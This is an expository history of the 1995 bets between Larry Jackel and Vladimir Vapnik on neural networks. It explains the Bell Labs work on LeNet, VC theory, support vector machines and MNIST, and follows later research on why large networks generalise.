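# The 1995 Jackel–Vapnik bets on neural networks

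## Neural networks and kernel methods at Bell Labs before 1995

In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a machine-learning department at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Vladimir Vapnik, a theorist in the department, made two bets about large neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why such networks work, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Jackel lost the first bet because the networks remained unexplained, and Vapnik lost the second because people were still using them. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton showed students the document recording the bets and told them that both men had been wrong.

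### The department at Holmdel

Jackel's group, the Adaptive Systems Research Department, worked in Holmdel, New Jersey. According to the historian Harry Law's *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* (2023), Jackel and Richard Howard founded it in 1984 to build silicon chips wired somewhat like nerve tissue. Both men ran Bell Labs departments for electronic devices. AT&T had just given up its regional telephone companies in an antitrust settlement and wanted research that could turn into products. The US Postal Service supplied thousands of handwritten zip codes, which gave the group a problem with an obvious customer.

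LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto. Vapnik came at the end of 1990 from the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, where he had worked since 1961. Léon Bottou, who had written a neural network simulator with LeCun as a student in France, also worked there, as did Corinna Cortes, Isabelle Guyon and her husband Bernhard Boser, who designed chips for neural networks. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon remembers the lab as stimulating and competitive. She shared an office with Vapnik and had heated discussions with him.

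### Backpropagation and the convolutional network

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, developed in 1957, was the ancestor of the networks in Holmdel. It could have several layers, but Rosenblatt trained only the last one and left the others fixed. Cortes and Vapnik write in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) that nobody at the time had an algorithm for adjusting all the weights (the connection strengths) together. LeCun told Tom Mitchell in an interview for the podcast *Machine Learning* that one reason was that the units of the day were binary. A unit that jumps from off to on has no slope, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, which leaves no way to tell which direction to adjust the weight.

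With smooth units the slope exists, and backpropagation is a method for computing it. Take an image of a 7. Each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer below, until the last layer produces ten scores, one per digit. A formula turns the gap between these scores and the right answer into a single number, the error $E$. For every weight $w$, backpropagation then finds $\partial E/\partial w$, the rate at which the error would change if $w$ changed a little. The calculation starts at the last layer, where a weight acts on the error directly, and uses the slopes there to get the slopes one layer down, and so on to the input. Every weight then takes a small step downhill,

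$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. One step achieves very little. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains, accuracy builds up over thousands or millions of examples. Several people found the method independently, LeCun among them, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

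LeCun told Mitchell that he was attracted to networks with several layers because they could learn their own features, the intermediate descriptions of an image on which the final decision rests. Most pattern recognition at the time trained only the classifier. He also built some knowledge of images into the wiring of his convolutional network. A stroke that helps to identify a digit in one corner of the picture is likely to help elsewhere, so the network applies the same small filter at every position, and training by backpropagation determines what the filter responds to. In LeNet 1, an early version, four filters scan a 28 by 28 image and produce four maps of 24 by 24 values. The next layer averages neighbouring values and halves each map to 12 by 12, which makes small shifts and distortions matter less. Another round of filtering and averaging produces twelve 4 by 4 maps, from which the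 last layer computes the ten scores. LeNet 1 needs about 100,000 multiplications and additions to read a digit, but it has only about 3,000 adjustable numbers because so many connections share the same weights.

LeCun arrived in Holmdel in October 1988 with the code already written. The department gave him a big computer and about 7,000 zip-code digits, then a huge collection. He told Mitchell that within two months he had beaten all earlier results on them. Law reports a similar improvement, with error rates falling from 6% for the group's 1988 system to 5% for LeCun's first network and 3.4% for the 1990 version, compared with an estimated 2.5% for people. Law also points out that these results depended on a lot of human work. Postal Service contractors had already separated the zip codes into single digits, a step that LeCun and his colleagues later called a very difficult problem in itself.

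### Vapnik's theory of generalisation

None of this explained why a network that fit its training digits should also classify new ones correctly. Vapnik had worked on that question in Moscow with Alexey Chervonenkis. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Vapnik and Chervonenkis first proved a guarantee for Rosenblatt's perceptron, and by the 1970s had moved on to a general theory based on a measure of capacity.

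The theory distinguishes two error rates. The training error, $R_{emp}$, is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. The true error, $R$, is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, which nobody can observe directly. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the two will be close given enough examples, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses is close to one half. Training, however, picks a classifier because it does well on the examples. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, written at Holmdel in 1991, Vapnik stresses that the two error rates must therefore be close for every classifier in the family at once, including the one for which they differ most.

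Whether they do depends on how flexible the family is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured flexibility by the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) illustrates it with straight lines in a plane. If three points form a triangle, then for each of the eight ways of labelling them "plus" or "minus", some line separates the pluses from the minuses. No arrangement of four points allows this for all sixteen labellings, so the VC dimension of lines in the plane is three. A family that can produce every labelling of the training set will fit the set perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence about new cases.

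The generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the true error, turns this into a formula. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R \;\le\; R_{emp} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2N}{h}+1\right)-\ln\frac{\eta}{4}}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is the VC dimension of the family, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $\eta$ is the accepted probability that the inequality fails. The bound holds for any data source, as long as the training examples and the new cases are drawn independently from it.

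With $N = 60{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the bound holds with 95% probability. If $h = 600$, the numerator is $600 \times (\ln 200 + 1) + 4.4$, or about 3,783. Dividing by 60,000 and taking the square root gives an added term of 0.25. A classifier from this family with no training errors therefore has a true error of at most 25%, which is a weak guarantee. If $h = 60{,}000$, the same steps give 1.30, and the bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. (Both values of $h$ are illustrative, not taken from an actual network.) Burges calculated that with 10,000 examples, the added term passes 1 once $h$ exceeds about 0.37 times the number of examples.

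A vacuous bound guarantees nothing, but the classifier may still do well. Burges cites the nearest-neighbour method, which stores all the training examples and gives a new case the label of the closest one. Its VC dimension is infinite, yet it often works well. People used the number of adjustable parameters as a rough guide to $h$, but the two can differ. Burges describes a family of functions, built from a sine wave, that has one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

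From the formula, Vapnik derived the advice to arrange families of classifiers in order of increasing capacity, train the best classifier in each, and choose the one with the smallest sum of training error and the added term. He applied this method to neural networks and showed no hostility to them. One can control a network's capacity by changing the number of units, penalizing large weights or blurring the input images. In his 1991 paper he reported that methods of this sort had cut the error of LeCun's network on the postal digits from 5.1% to about 4%, and that retraining on the examples nearest to each new digit had cut it to 3.3%. He concluded that dramatic gains would require new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms. In the acknowledgements he thanked Jackel, among others, for helping to make the theory accessible to neural network researchers.

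### The support vector machine

The new method came out of the same office. In the 1960s Vapnik had devised an algorithm for separating two classes of points with a flat boundary. Many such boundaries usually exist, and his algorithm chose the one with the widest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. Guyon recalls that Boser decided to program it in 1991, in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. It did well, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the input values so that the boundary could curve. Guyon proposed a way to do this with less computation, which she knew from a 1960s technique called potential functions. Vapnik resisted at first because the technique's inventors had belonged to a rival team at his Moscow institute, but Boser tried it anyway.

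Boser, Guyon and Vapnik published the method, later named the support vector machine (SVM), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992). Each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the boundary is the set of points where $w\cdot x + b = 0$. The method minimises $\|w\|^2$ while keeping $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1$ for every example. The margin, measured from one class to the other, is $2/\|w\|$, so the smallest $\|w\|$ gives the widest margin. Only the examples exactly on the edge of the margin, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Deleting all the other examples and training again would give the same boundary.

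To get a curved boundary, one can map each image into a space with many more coordinates, such as all products of up to four pixel values, and separate the classes there with a flat one. For images of 256 pixels this space has about a billion dimensions. But the algorithm uses the examples only through dot products $x\cdot x'$ (multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the results), and a simple function can deliver the dot product in the large space without anyone constructing it. This function is the kernel. For products of up to $q$ pixel values it is

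$$K(x,x') = (x\cdot x' + 1)^q.$$

The classifier computes the kernel between a new image and each support vector, takes a weighted sum of the results, adds $b$, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. Methods that classify by this kind of weighted comparison with stored examples are called kernel methods. In 1995 Cortes and Vapnik added the "soft margin", which lets some training examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary for a penalty, so the method also works when no boundary separates the classes perfectly.

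A flat boundary in a billion dimensions has a VC dimension of about a billion, and the bound above is useless for it. Boser and colleagues had another argument. Leave one example out, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. If it was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the classifier gets it right. Errors can come only from support vectors, and so, on average over training sets,

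$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected number of support vectors}}{\text{number of training examples}}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. On 7,300 postal digits, Cortes and Vapnik found between 127 and 200 support vectors for each of the ten classifiers (one per digit), depending on the kernel. The ratio of support vectors to digits never exceeded 0.03, and the measured error of a single classifier never exceeded 1.5%. Using products of seven pixels instead of two raised the number of dimensions from about 33,000 to about $10^{16}$, while the error of the ten classifiers combined fell from 4.7% to 4.3%. LeNet 1 had an error of 5.1% on these digits.

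This is a much better guarantee than the VC bound, but it is available only after training, when one can count the support vectors. It is also not a full explanation. Burges, a colleague at Bell Labs and an advocate of the method, wrote in 1998 that no theory yet guaranteed good generalisation for SVMs, and that some common kernels have infinite VC dimension.

In an SVM, the designer fixes the features in advance by choosing the kernel, and training sets one layer of weights on top of them. This problem is convex, meaning that any downhill path on the error surface leads to the same lowest value, so two people who train on the same data get the same classifier. A neural network learns its features as well, and its error surface is not convex. The result therefore depends on the starting weights, and a better solution may exist. LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues sorted learning methods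 in this way in their abstract *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, by the kind of function the methods minimise and how they minimise it.

### The 1995 comparison on handwritten digits

By then the department had tested its methods against each other. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) reported the results and had eleven authors, including Vapnik. A shorter version by the same eleven, *Comparison of classifier methods* (Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, 1994), had appeared the previous October.

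The data came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Census employees had written the original training digits, and less cooperative high-school students had written the test digits. Recognisers with under 1% error on the employees' digits did much worse on the students'. The department mixed the two sets, divided them again into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and called the result MNIST. It did this partly because Vapnik's methods for matching capacity to data assume that the training and test sets come from the same source.

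| Method | Test error | Memory | Time per digit | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.4% | 12 MB | 1 s | none |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 0.49 MB | 0.1 s | 7 days |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 0.012 MB | 0.015 s | 3 days |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 0.068 MB | 0.03 s | 14 days |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 0.24 MB | 0.04 s | 20 days |
| SVM (soft margin) | 1.1% | 11 MB | 2 s | 10 days |

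The lowest error rate, 0.7%, came from a committee of three LeNet 4 networks, with the training of the second and third focused on digits that were hard for the earlier ones. The group estimated the uncertainty of each error rate at about 0.1 percentage points and human error at 0.2%.

The SVM tied with LeNet 4 on accuracy and came slightly behind LeNet 5, though the conditions mostly favoured the networks. LeNet 5 and the committee trained on extra, artificially distorted copies of the digits, and LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 came out of a series of experiments with different designs. Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks, tried one kernel, and did no preprocessing. Their SVM also had no built-in knowledge of images, which is why LeCun and colleagues called its accuracy "most remarkable". It would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way, whereas a convolutional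 network relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

LeNet 4 used less than a hundredth of the SVM's memory and read a digit more than sixty times as fast, because the SVM had to compare each new digit with some 25,000 stored ones. The SVM trained faster, but the group thought training time hardly mattered to a customer. They acknowledged that the SVM was new and could improve, but expected the networks' advantage to grow as training sets grew.

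In its best form, the fully connected network in the table had about 123,300 weights, twice as many as there were training images. By the usual rough count of capacity, it should not have generalised at all. LeCun and his colleagues, including Jackel and Vapnik, wrote in the paper that its low error "remains somewhat of a mystery". They conjectured that training starts with small weights, at which a network behaves much like a simple one-layer classifier, and that its effective capacity grows only as the weights do. They added that a better theoretical understanding was definitely needed.

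## The two bets and their terms

Jackel and Vapnik were among the authors who called for a better theory of neural networks. They made their bets the same year and reportedly signed a sheet with the terms on 14 March 1995, with LeCun as witness and a fancy dinner as the stake. Hinton paraphrased the terms in his 2012 lecture as follows.

| | Bet on understanding | Bet on use |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | By 2000, people will understand theoretically why big neural networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets | By 2005, nobody will be using big networks like that |
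| Bet for it | Jackel | Vapnik |
| Bet against it | Vapnik | Jackel |
| Winner | Vapnik | Jackel |

Hinton also described a side clause under which Vapnik would still win the bet on understanding if he found the explanation himself. Hinton did not mention the day, the stake or the witness, so there is less evidence for those details than for the terms.

LeCun knew both men well. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, excerpted in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he recalled that the whole department sat along one corridor and that he later became its head, and therefore Vapnik's boss. He was not neutral about the subject of the bets, though a witness doesn't need to be. He liked kernel methods as general-purpose classifiers but called them "merely glorified template matching". Hinton mentioned no referee, and without one Jackel and Vapnik would have had to agree between themselves on who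 had won.

### Hinton's lecture

The lecture was part of *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a Coursera course whose recordings and slides Hinton lists on his university page. He had not worked in Jackel's department and got the sheet second-hand. The slides for *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, label the sheet a historical document from the Adaptive Systems Research Department.

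The sheet comes last in the lecture, after an argument about why most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. On the slide before it, Hinton and colleagues argue that SVMs were "never a good bet" for tasks that need good representations, such as recognising objects in images. They describe the SVM as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, because it too learns only one layer of weights. They do recommend SVMs for noisy data that have fewer than about 100 dimensions and a structure that a fairly simple model can capture.

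Hinton introduced the sheet as a chance to see what people had believed in 1995 and how wrong they had been. He had helped make backpropagation popular and was using the bets to support his own account of its decline. His wording therefore calls for some care, especially on the bet on use, where it matters a good deal. His involvement is no reason to doubt his version of who bet what.

### What would have counted as understanding

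According to Hinton, Jackel and Vapnik used "understand" to mean a theoretical understanding in terms of conditions and bounds. A general explanation of why networks do well would not have been enough. The department's own 1995 conjecture about small starting weights was an explanation of this kind, since it included no theorem or number.

The conditions would have to state when a large network can be expected to work, since backpropagation can't succeed on every problem. LeCun gave the example of an error surface like a golf course, flat with a tiny hole, which leaves no slope to follow. He also mentioned theoretical results suggesting that finding good weights, even for a fairly small network, can be as hard as breaking RSA encryption. Those results concern pathological cases and exact solutions, whereas an approximate solution is enough in most applications. A satisfactory theory would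 therefore need conditions that exclude such error surfaces and that real data, such as handwritten digits, meet.

The bounds would have to limit the error on new cases, and presumably both men had in mind bounds tight enough to be informative. If any proved bound counted, Jackel could have won on the day he signed. As LeCun pointed out, neural networks have a finite VC dimension and therefore have generalisation bounds, but these are "terrible" and of no practical use. For the fully connected network in the 1995 comparison, a VC bound based on the number of weights is vacuous.

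It also had to explain the low error. To satisfy the bet, someone had to derive that error from facts about the network, the data and the training, and for the fully connected network the result should have come out near the measured 1.6%. Testing a network on enough new examples, as the department had done with its digits, gives a tight estimate of its true error but doesn't explain it. LeCun said that in practice people choose between models by validation, meaning tests on examples held back from training, and that nobody uses generalisation bounds for this.

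Hinton gave no threshold for how near the bound had to be. LeCun thought the SVM's bounds were as useless as all the others, which seems too harsh for the postal digits, where the bound based on counting support vectors came within a few percentage points of the measured error. But the support vectors can be counted only after training, and it's unclear from Hinton's paraphrase whether a similar guarantee for networks, available only after training, would have satisfied Vapnik.

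The word "big" made Jackel's side of the bet harder. LeCun advised making a network considerably larger than the task requires, because a larger network has many equally good solutions and training finds one of them more easily. But a larger network is also more likely to overfit, which means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Bounds based on capacity also get worse as the network grows. So the change that helped training made the available theory less informative, and Jackel had bet that someone would resolve this problem within five years.

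### The side clause

With the side clause, the bet on understanding could end in three ways:

- Nobody explains the networks by 2000, and Vapnik wins.
- Vapnik explains them, and Vapnik wins.
- Somebody else explains them, and Jackel wins.

The clause cost Jackel more than it may seem to. Let $p$ be the probability that anyone finds the explanation in time, and $s$ the probability that, if someone does, it is Vapnik. Jackel then wins with probability

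$$p\,(1-s).$$

With equal stakes he should want this to be at least one half. If he gave Vapnik a one-in-four chance of being the one, so that $s = 0.25$, he needed to be at least 67% confident that an explanation was coming. If he thought Vapnik as likely to find it as everyone else put together, he needed to be certain of an explanation just for the bet to be fair. (These numbers are only illustrations. Neither man is known to have put odds on it.)

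Vapnik was also a serious candidate to solve the problem. He had spent decades on the theory of generalisation, and in 1991 he had applied it to LeCun's network. The clause removed a small incentive for him to leave the problem alone, since without it he would have owed Jackel a dinner for solving it. Jackel ran the department that would have got the credit, so he could have lost the bet this way without minding much.

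Hinton's summary doesn't cover cases where Vapnik found the explanation with a colleague or someone else built one on his theory. This never mattered, because no explanation that met the definition had appeared by 2000.

### The wording of the bet on use

In Hinton's paraphrase, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks "like that", trained with backpropagation. The sheet itself reportedly refers more narrowly to networks essentially like those of 1995. This wording favours Vapnik, because he could win even if many people still used large networks trained with backpropagation, provided that the networks had changed enough since 1995.

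People could disagree about how much a network can change and still be essentially a 1995 network. The networks that Jackel and Vapnik knew had from tens of thousands to somewhat over a hundred thousand adjustable weights, and smooth units whose output levels off for large inputs. Researchers later changed several of these features. LeCun told Mitchell that he and others had once thought very deep networks had to be trained layer by layer before backpropagation would work. Researchers found they could skip that stage if they used a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, scaled the values inside the network properly, and added a few other tricks. A network with these changes is arguably still essentially a 1995 network, because it consists of layers of simple units, all trained by backpropagation. But one could also argue that the changes are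 what made deep networks practical, and that Vapnik had bet only against the older kind. If the deadline had been in 2015, the two men might have had a real dispute over this.

In 2005, LeCun was still training a convolutional network with about 91,000 adjustable parameters, using the method he had published for LeNet 5 in 1998. The network closely resembled those in the department's 1995 comparison, so Vapnik lost under either wording of the bet.

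"Nobody" is also a strict term. If it is taken literally, one person who insisted on using such a network would decide the bet. Vapnik probably meant that nobody with a serious problem to solve would choose one, but Hinton's version doesn't include that qualification.

### What each man was betting on

Jackel bet that people would understand large neural networks by 2000 and would still be using them in 2005. Vapnik bet that no one would explain them by 2000, unless he did so himself, and that people would have stopped using them by 2005. These positions could suggest that both men expected practice to follow theory, with a method's survival depending on whether it had a good theory.

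The inference fits Jackel reasonably well, though he had another reason to expect the networks to last: his department was building them into products. It fits Vapnik less well because of the side clause. He allowed that he might explain the networks by 2000, and he still bet that they would be gone by 2005. If he took that possibility seriously, a lack of theory can't have been his only reason. He may have thought that anyone who understood why networks worked could build something better. This guess fits his 1991 paper, where he looked to new principles for dramatic gains.

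LeCun treated the two questions as separate. He told Mitchell that it was "completely wrong methodologically" to work on a method because one can analyse it, and to dismiss a better one because the theory doesn't apply to it. On that view, a network could be the right thing to use even if it was unexplained. That is what happened, though neither Jackel nor Vapnik had bet on it.

### The settlement

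Under the terms, Vapnik won the bet on understanding and Jackel won the bet on use. Hinton's verdict that "they were both wrong" is correct in that each man lost one bet, but it would be unfair as a description of everything they had predicted, since each also won one.

Hinton seems to have had something else in mind. He went on to tell his students that a shortage of computing power and data had held large networks back, not the missing theory or any hopeless flaw in the networks. The bets did not cover what had held networks back. Jackel had bet that a theory would come, which doesn't commit him to the view that networks needed one to succeed.

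If the reported stake applied to each bet separately, each man owed the other a fancy dinner. Hinton did not mention whether either of them paid.

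## The 2000 deadline: did anyone understand why large networks work?

By the standard of the bet, nobody understood by 2000 why large networks work. Jackel could have pointed to one theorem of the right kind, but it gave useless numbers for real networks. Later theorems do better, and a few give informative numbers. As of December 2026, no theory yet lets anyone predict when a large network will generalise, and how well.

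The statistician Leo Breiman also asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters don't overfit. It was one of the questions in some reflections he wrote after refereeing papers for a neural network conference. Mikhail Belkin (2019) put the question on a slide in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, a talk at MIT, and said that "at least some answers" now existed.

### Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights

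Jackel's best argument was a theorem that Peter Bartlett published in 1996 in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. Bartlett proved that a network's error on new cases can depend on the size of its weights, regardless of how many it has. The journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, came out in 1998, well before the deadline.

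The idea is close to the department's 1995 conjecture about small weights. If the weights are small, every unit stays in the range where it responds almost linearly, which limits what the network can do. The VC dimension doesn't reflect this limit, because it counts a labelling even when the network's outputs barely differ from zero. Bartlett used a stricter measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only labellings that the network can produce with outputs at least a margin $\gamma$ from the threshold. A family of two-layer networks with unlimited units but limited weights has an infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension.

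For two classes, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R \;\le\; R_\gamma + \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(d\,\ln\frac{50eN}{d}\,\log_2(1250N)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $R_\gamma$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by less than $\gamma$, and $d$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$. In a two-layer network with $n$ inputs of limited size, $d$ grows at most roughly as $A^6\log n/\gamma^4$ regardless of the number of units, where $A$ is a limit on the sum of the absolute weights going into any one unit.

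Bartlett had a proof, while the department had only a conjecture, and he called his result a "plausible explanation" of why networks generalise. He also credited Vapnik with being the first to use the size of a classifier's outputs in this way, for linear classifiers. The side clause might therefore have caused an argument if the theorem had been good enough.

It wasn't, because $d$ is far too large. With 60,000 training examples, the added term drops below 1 only if $d$ is below about 100. But if the weights into a unit add up to 10, $A^6$ is a million, before including the margin or the constants. A unit connected to all 784 pixels of a digit reaches a total of 10 when its weights average 0.013. For deeper networks, the power of $A$ is higher.

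Theorists improved the bound over the next two decades, and many came to accept that bounds of this type explain generalisation at least qualitatively. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculated the best of these later bounds for networks trained by backpropagation on real data and found that they were vacuous. So Bartlett had supplied conditions, but his bound was too loose to account for measured error rates, and the bet had ruled out a qualitative explanation.

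### Measuring capacity by experiment

Before the bets, the department had tried to measure the VC dimension of learning machines, which might work even if nobody could calculate a useful value. In *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) took two separate sets of examples and looked for the largest difference in error rate between them that any classifier in a family could produce. This difference shrinks as the sets grow, and it shrinks more slowly for more flexible families. The researchers derived a formula for how it shrinks and fitted it to their measurements to estimate the VC dimension.

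"Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine" (1994) reported measurements for several types of linear classifier, which did not explain why large networks work. The method searches for the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on two data sets. In a network with several trained layers, that search is a non-convex problem, so a small measured difference may only mean that the search failed.

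The method also assumed that the true relation between error and sample size has the same algebraic form as the VC bound. In *On the Effective VC Dimension*, Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) said this assumption needed serious discussion, since the traditional bound "widely overestimates" the error. They got a much tighter result by bounding the difference between the errors on the training set and one particular test set, without using the true error. In 2000, Shao and colleagues were still working on how to choose the sample sizes for the 1994 experiment, in *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design*.

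Vapnik had turned his attention to support vector machines (SVMs). In the second edition of *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999), he wrote that the practical importance of capacity control had become clear only with SVMs and their large margins. He and Bartlett thus agreed that counting parameters was the wrong way to judge a classifier, but neither had a tight bound for a large neural network.

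### Networks that fit random labels

No one showed how badly the capacity approach failed until 2016, when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and trained standard networks on the 50,000 randomly labelled images without changing any settings. The table gives results without weight decay or artificially altered images, two common precautions against overfitting.

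| Network | Adjustable parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

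All four networks fitted their training images perfectly with the true labels and almost as well with random labels, which contained nothing to learn. Training on the random labels took only modestly longer. A larger Inception network memorised 95% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The two precautions don't explain the good results on true labels, since using both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from about 86% to 89%.

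This defeats any bound based on capacity alone, because such a bound depends only on the training error, the number of examples and the capacity of the family. For the Inception network, all three are the same in both runs. On random labels its true error is about 90%, so a valid bound must be at least that high. The bound is then just as high on the true labels, where the measured error was 14%. A better measure of the family's capacity can't help, since the family is the same in both runs. Bounds based on uniform stability (how much the result can change when someone replaces one training example) also fail, because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels.

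Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2N+n$ weights can produce any labelling of $N$ examples with $n$ inputs each. For 60,000 digits of 784 pixels that makes 120,784 weights, slightly fewer than the department's fully connected network had in 1995. (Their proof uses a specially constructed network, so it doesn't show that the 1995 one could have memorised random labels.)

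A bound can avoid this problem if it depends on something that differs between the two runs, such as the size of the weights at the end of training. Bartlett's bound depends on the weights' size, but it doesn't cover the newer units these networks used, which pass positive inputs through unchanged.

### Bounds that guarantee something

Dziugaite and Roy took this way out in 2017 and obtained what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a whole cloud of classifiers. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over the weights. After training, one picks a second distribution $Q$, and the classifier draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every image. In its simple form the bound is

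$$R(Q)\;\le\;R_{emp}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. A tight cloud, which fixes each weight precisely, makes this term large. If the error stays low over a wide region of weights, a wide cloud will do, and the term is smaller. Dziugaite and Roy centred $P$ on the random starting weights and $Q$ on the trained ones, and then used gradient descent to move and stretch $Q$ until the bound was as low as they could get it.

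They tested this on 55,000 MNIST digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. For a network with about 471,000 weights, KL was 5,144 and the cloud's training error was 2.8%. The simple formula gives a bound of 24% on the cloud's error, and the sharper version they used gives 16.1%. The cloud's measured error was about 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%. The best known upper limit on this network's VC dimension is 26 million. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. On random labels, the bound was 135%, which is correctly vacuous.

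I would not expect Vapnik to have paid up for this.

The bound is about five times the measured error, applies to a randomised version of the network, and can be computed only after training. Dziugaite and Roy guessed that backpropagation succeeds when it ends up in a wide region of good solutions, but they did not prove that it does so under any stated conditions. They wrote that they could not entirely explain how well the networks generalise. John Langford had earlier computed numerical bounds for neural networks on real problems in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*. In 2001, he and Rich Caruana did this for a small network with two hidden units.

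### Double descent and kernel methods

Other researchers gave up on bounds and studied what happens when a model fits its training data exactly. In the standard textbook account, a model's error on new cases first falls as the model grows, then rises as it starts to overfit. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and colleagues kept enlarging the model after its training error had reached zero, and the error on new cases fell again. They called this pattern double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work going back to 1989, six years before the bets.

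Belkin illustrated the likely mechanism in his 2019 talk by fitting a curve to some points. The curve swings wildly between the points when there are just enough units for it to pass through all of them. With a hundred times as many units, many curves fit, and the method produces one with small weights, which looks smooth.

Kernel methods behave the same way. In an earlier talk, *Fit Without Fear*, Belkin (2018) described kernel machines trained on MNIST until they fitted every label to within numerical precision. Their test error fell from about 1.9% after one pass through the data to about 1.1%, and stopping early hardly helped. Belkin, Ma and Mandal put their conclusion in the title of a 2018 paper, *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*. These findings weaken the contrast behind the bets, because kernel methods had the better theory but showed the same unexplained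 behaviour.

Belkin also used a kernel machine to argue that bounds of the usual type can't work. If about 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are random, no classifier can have an error much below 70%, and guessing gives 90%. The kernel machine fits all the noisy training labels, yet its test error falls between these two figures. A useful bound must therefore also fall between 70% and 90% when the training error is zero, so its constants must be nearly exact. The capacity term would have to reflect the amount of noise in the labels. Belkin thought this might be mathematically impossible.

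The neural tangent kernel connects the two methods more directly. Near its starting weights $w_0$, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. In a very wide network, with suitable scaling, each weight moves so little during training that the approximation holds throughout. Training then amounts to training a kernel machine with the fixed kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0)$, and theorists can prove that it converges and bound its error.

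This seems to supply conditions and bounds, but only for networks with a fixed kernel. Those networks don't learn their own features, and LeCun wanted several layers so that a network could. Belkin concedes in his review *Fit without fear* (2021) that "the jury is still out" on whether the kernel view can explain generalisation in neural networks. Pedro Domingos made a broader claim, covering any architecture, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). But his kernel depends on the path the weights take during training, so nobody can write it down beforehand.

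### The reply from VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that all this rests on a misreading of Vapnik. The VC dimension isn't the number of weights. For a linear classifier on $M$ features, with the data inside a sphere of radius 1, they use

$$h\le\min(\|w\|^2,\,M)+1.$$

While $M$ is small, $h$ grows with it. Once $M$ is large, capacity depends mainly on the size of the weights, which falls as more features become available. Capacity therefore falls, and so does the error. They also point out that critics use a bound whose added term scales as $\sqrt{h/N}$, although Vapnik had a better bound for small training errors, in which the term scales roughly as $h/N$.

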